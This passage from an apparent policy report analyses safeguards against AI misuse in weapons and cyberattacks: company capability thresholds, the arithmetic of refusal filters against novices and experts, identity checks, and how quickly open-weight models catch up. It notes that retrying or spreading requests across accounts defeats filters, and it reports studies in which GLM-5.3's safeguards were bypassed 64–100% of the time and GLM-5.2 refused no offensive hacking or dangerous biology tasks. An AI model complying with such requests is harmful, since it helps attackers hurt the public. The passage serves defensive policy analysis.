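The OpenAI and Anthropic thresholds, however, cover novices who make known weapons and experts who make new or much more dangerous ones, but not experts who make known weapons faster or more reliably. This gap matters little if a model crosses the novice threshold first, because the resulting safeguards apply to everyone. It could matter if a model greatly helps specialists but still makes errors that cause beginners to fail, which is roughly what some of the trials with trained biologists found.

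For cyberattacks, OpenAI's thresholds depend on what the model can do, such as automating attacks on well-defended targets, and not on the user's skill. Anthropic's February 2026 policy had no formal cyber threshold. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that, in practice, both companies require organisations to register to use the models that are best at exploiting security flaws.

### Matching safeguards to attackers

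Refusals and automatic filters work best against people who need a lot of help. Even a filter that misses many dangerous requests can stop nearly all novices, though it will hardly slow an expert. Suppose a filter blocks half of all dangerous requests at random. A novice who needs answers to ten of them will get all ten about once in 1,000 attempts, while an expert who needs only one will get it half the time.

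But if the novice can try each request three times, they get all ten answers about 26% of the time. Filters need to catch repeated attempts as well as single questions, which is harder when someone spreads the questions over several accounts or several companies' models.

Filters also suit large numbers of users because wrongly refusing a request usually does little harm. Suppose 100 of a company's 100 million users are planning a serious attack, and a detector flags 99% of them along with 0.1% of everyone else. It will flag 99 attackers and about 100,000 innocent people. Refusing to answer those innocent people would annoy them, but investigating them all or reporting them to the police would be impractical and unjust.

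Identity checks and investigations make more sense when only a small group can use the strongest models. If only 10,000 people have access to a model, the same detector will flag about ten innocent users, and staff can look at each case. They can also study a user's behaviour over months, which may reveal a project that no single request would.

Identity checks are weak against the most capable people, who often have good credentials. Bruce Ivins, the FBI's suspect in the 2001 anthrax attacks, would have passed almost any check on whether he had a legitimate reason to study anthrax. A state can set up a convincing company, and criminals can buy stolen accounts. Providers therefore need to keep logs and limit what each user may do, even after the user has passed a check.

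If attacks are limited mainly by a lack of intent, neither kind of safeguard does much to affect that. Companies would achieve more by noticing when a user is becoming violent, declining to encourage them and, in serious cases, warning somebody who can intervene.

### How long access limits last

All these measures work only if the company controls the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and remove its safeguards, and its developer can't take it back. Access rules can therefore hold back low-skill actors only until open-weight models catch up.

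In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The best open-weight model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that it scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The best closed models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart caution that some scores come from only a few tests.

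Attackers had to wait slightly less than that, because the estimate measures how far behind the model was in October. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August and held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested it. An ability that closed models had in March was therefore free to download five or six months later.

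Other estimates are similar. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). In December it found that the gap had broadly held, with the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro performing about as well as Anthropic's Mythos 5 from June (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). The gap is shorter on general tests, at 93 days for the same model according to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

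Once the weights are public, the remaining safeguards are weak. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, got around GLM-5.3's safeguards 64–100% of the time with simple methods. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, but the nonprofit SaferAI got a similar result with the previous version, GLM-5.2. It refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive hacking or potentially dangerous biology, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

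Cost may hold some amateurs back a little longer. GLM-5.3 is too large for an ordinary computer, though Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models able to run on consumer hardware match the leading ones within a year. Renting access is easier. Epoch AI's researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each, which is an OC1 amateur's entire budget. The researchers weren't amateurs, so their result doesn't show that a beginner could do the same.

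A six-month delay doesn't reduce the number of would-be attackers, since new people form the intent while others lose it. Its value depends on what defenders do in the meantime. Anthropic at first gave Claude Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Neither novices nor experts can later exploit the flaws that defenders fixed in time.

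Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, agrees with Western intelligence agencies that it is no longer possible to keep powerful hacking abilities away from malicious people. That is probably right over a year or more, but a head start for defenders can still prevent a lot of attacks. A head start helps less in biology, where defence is much slower.
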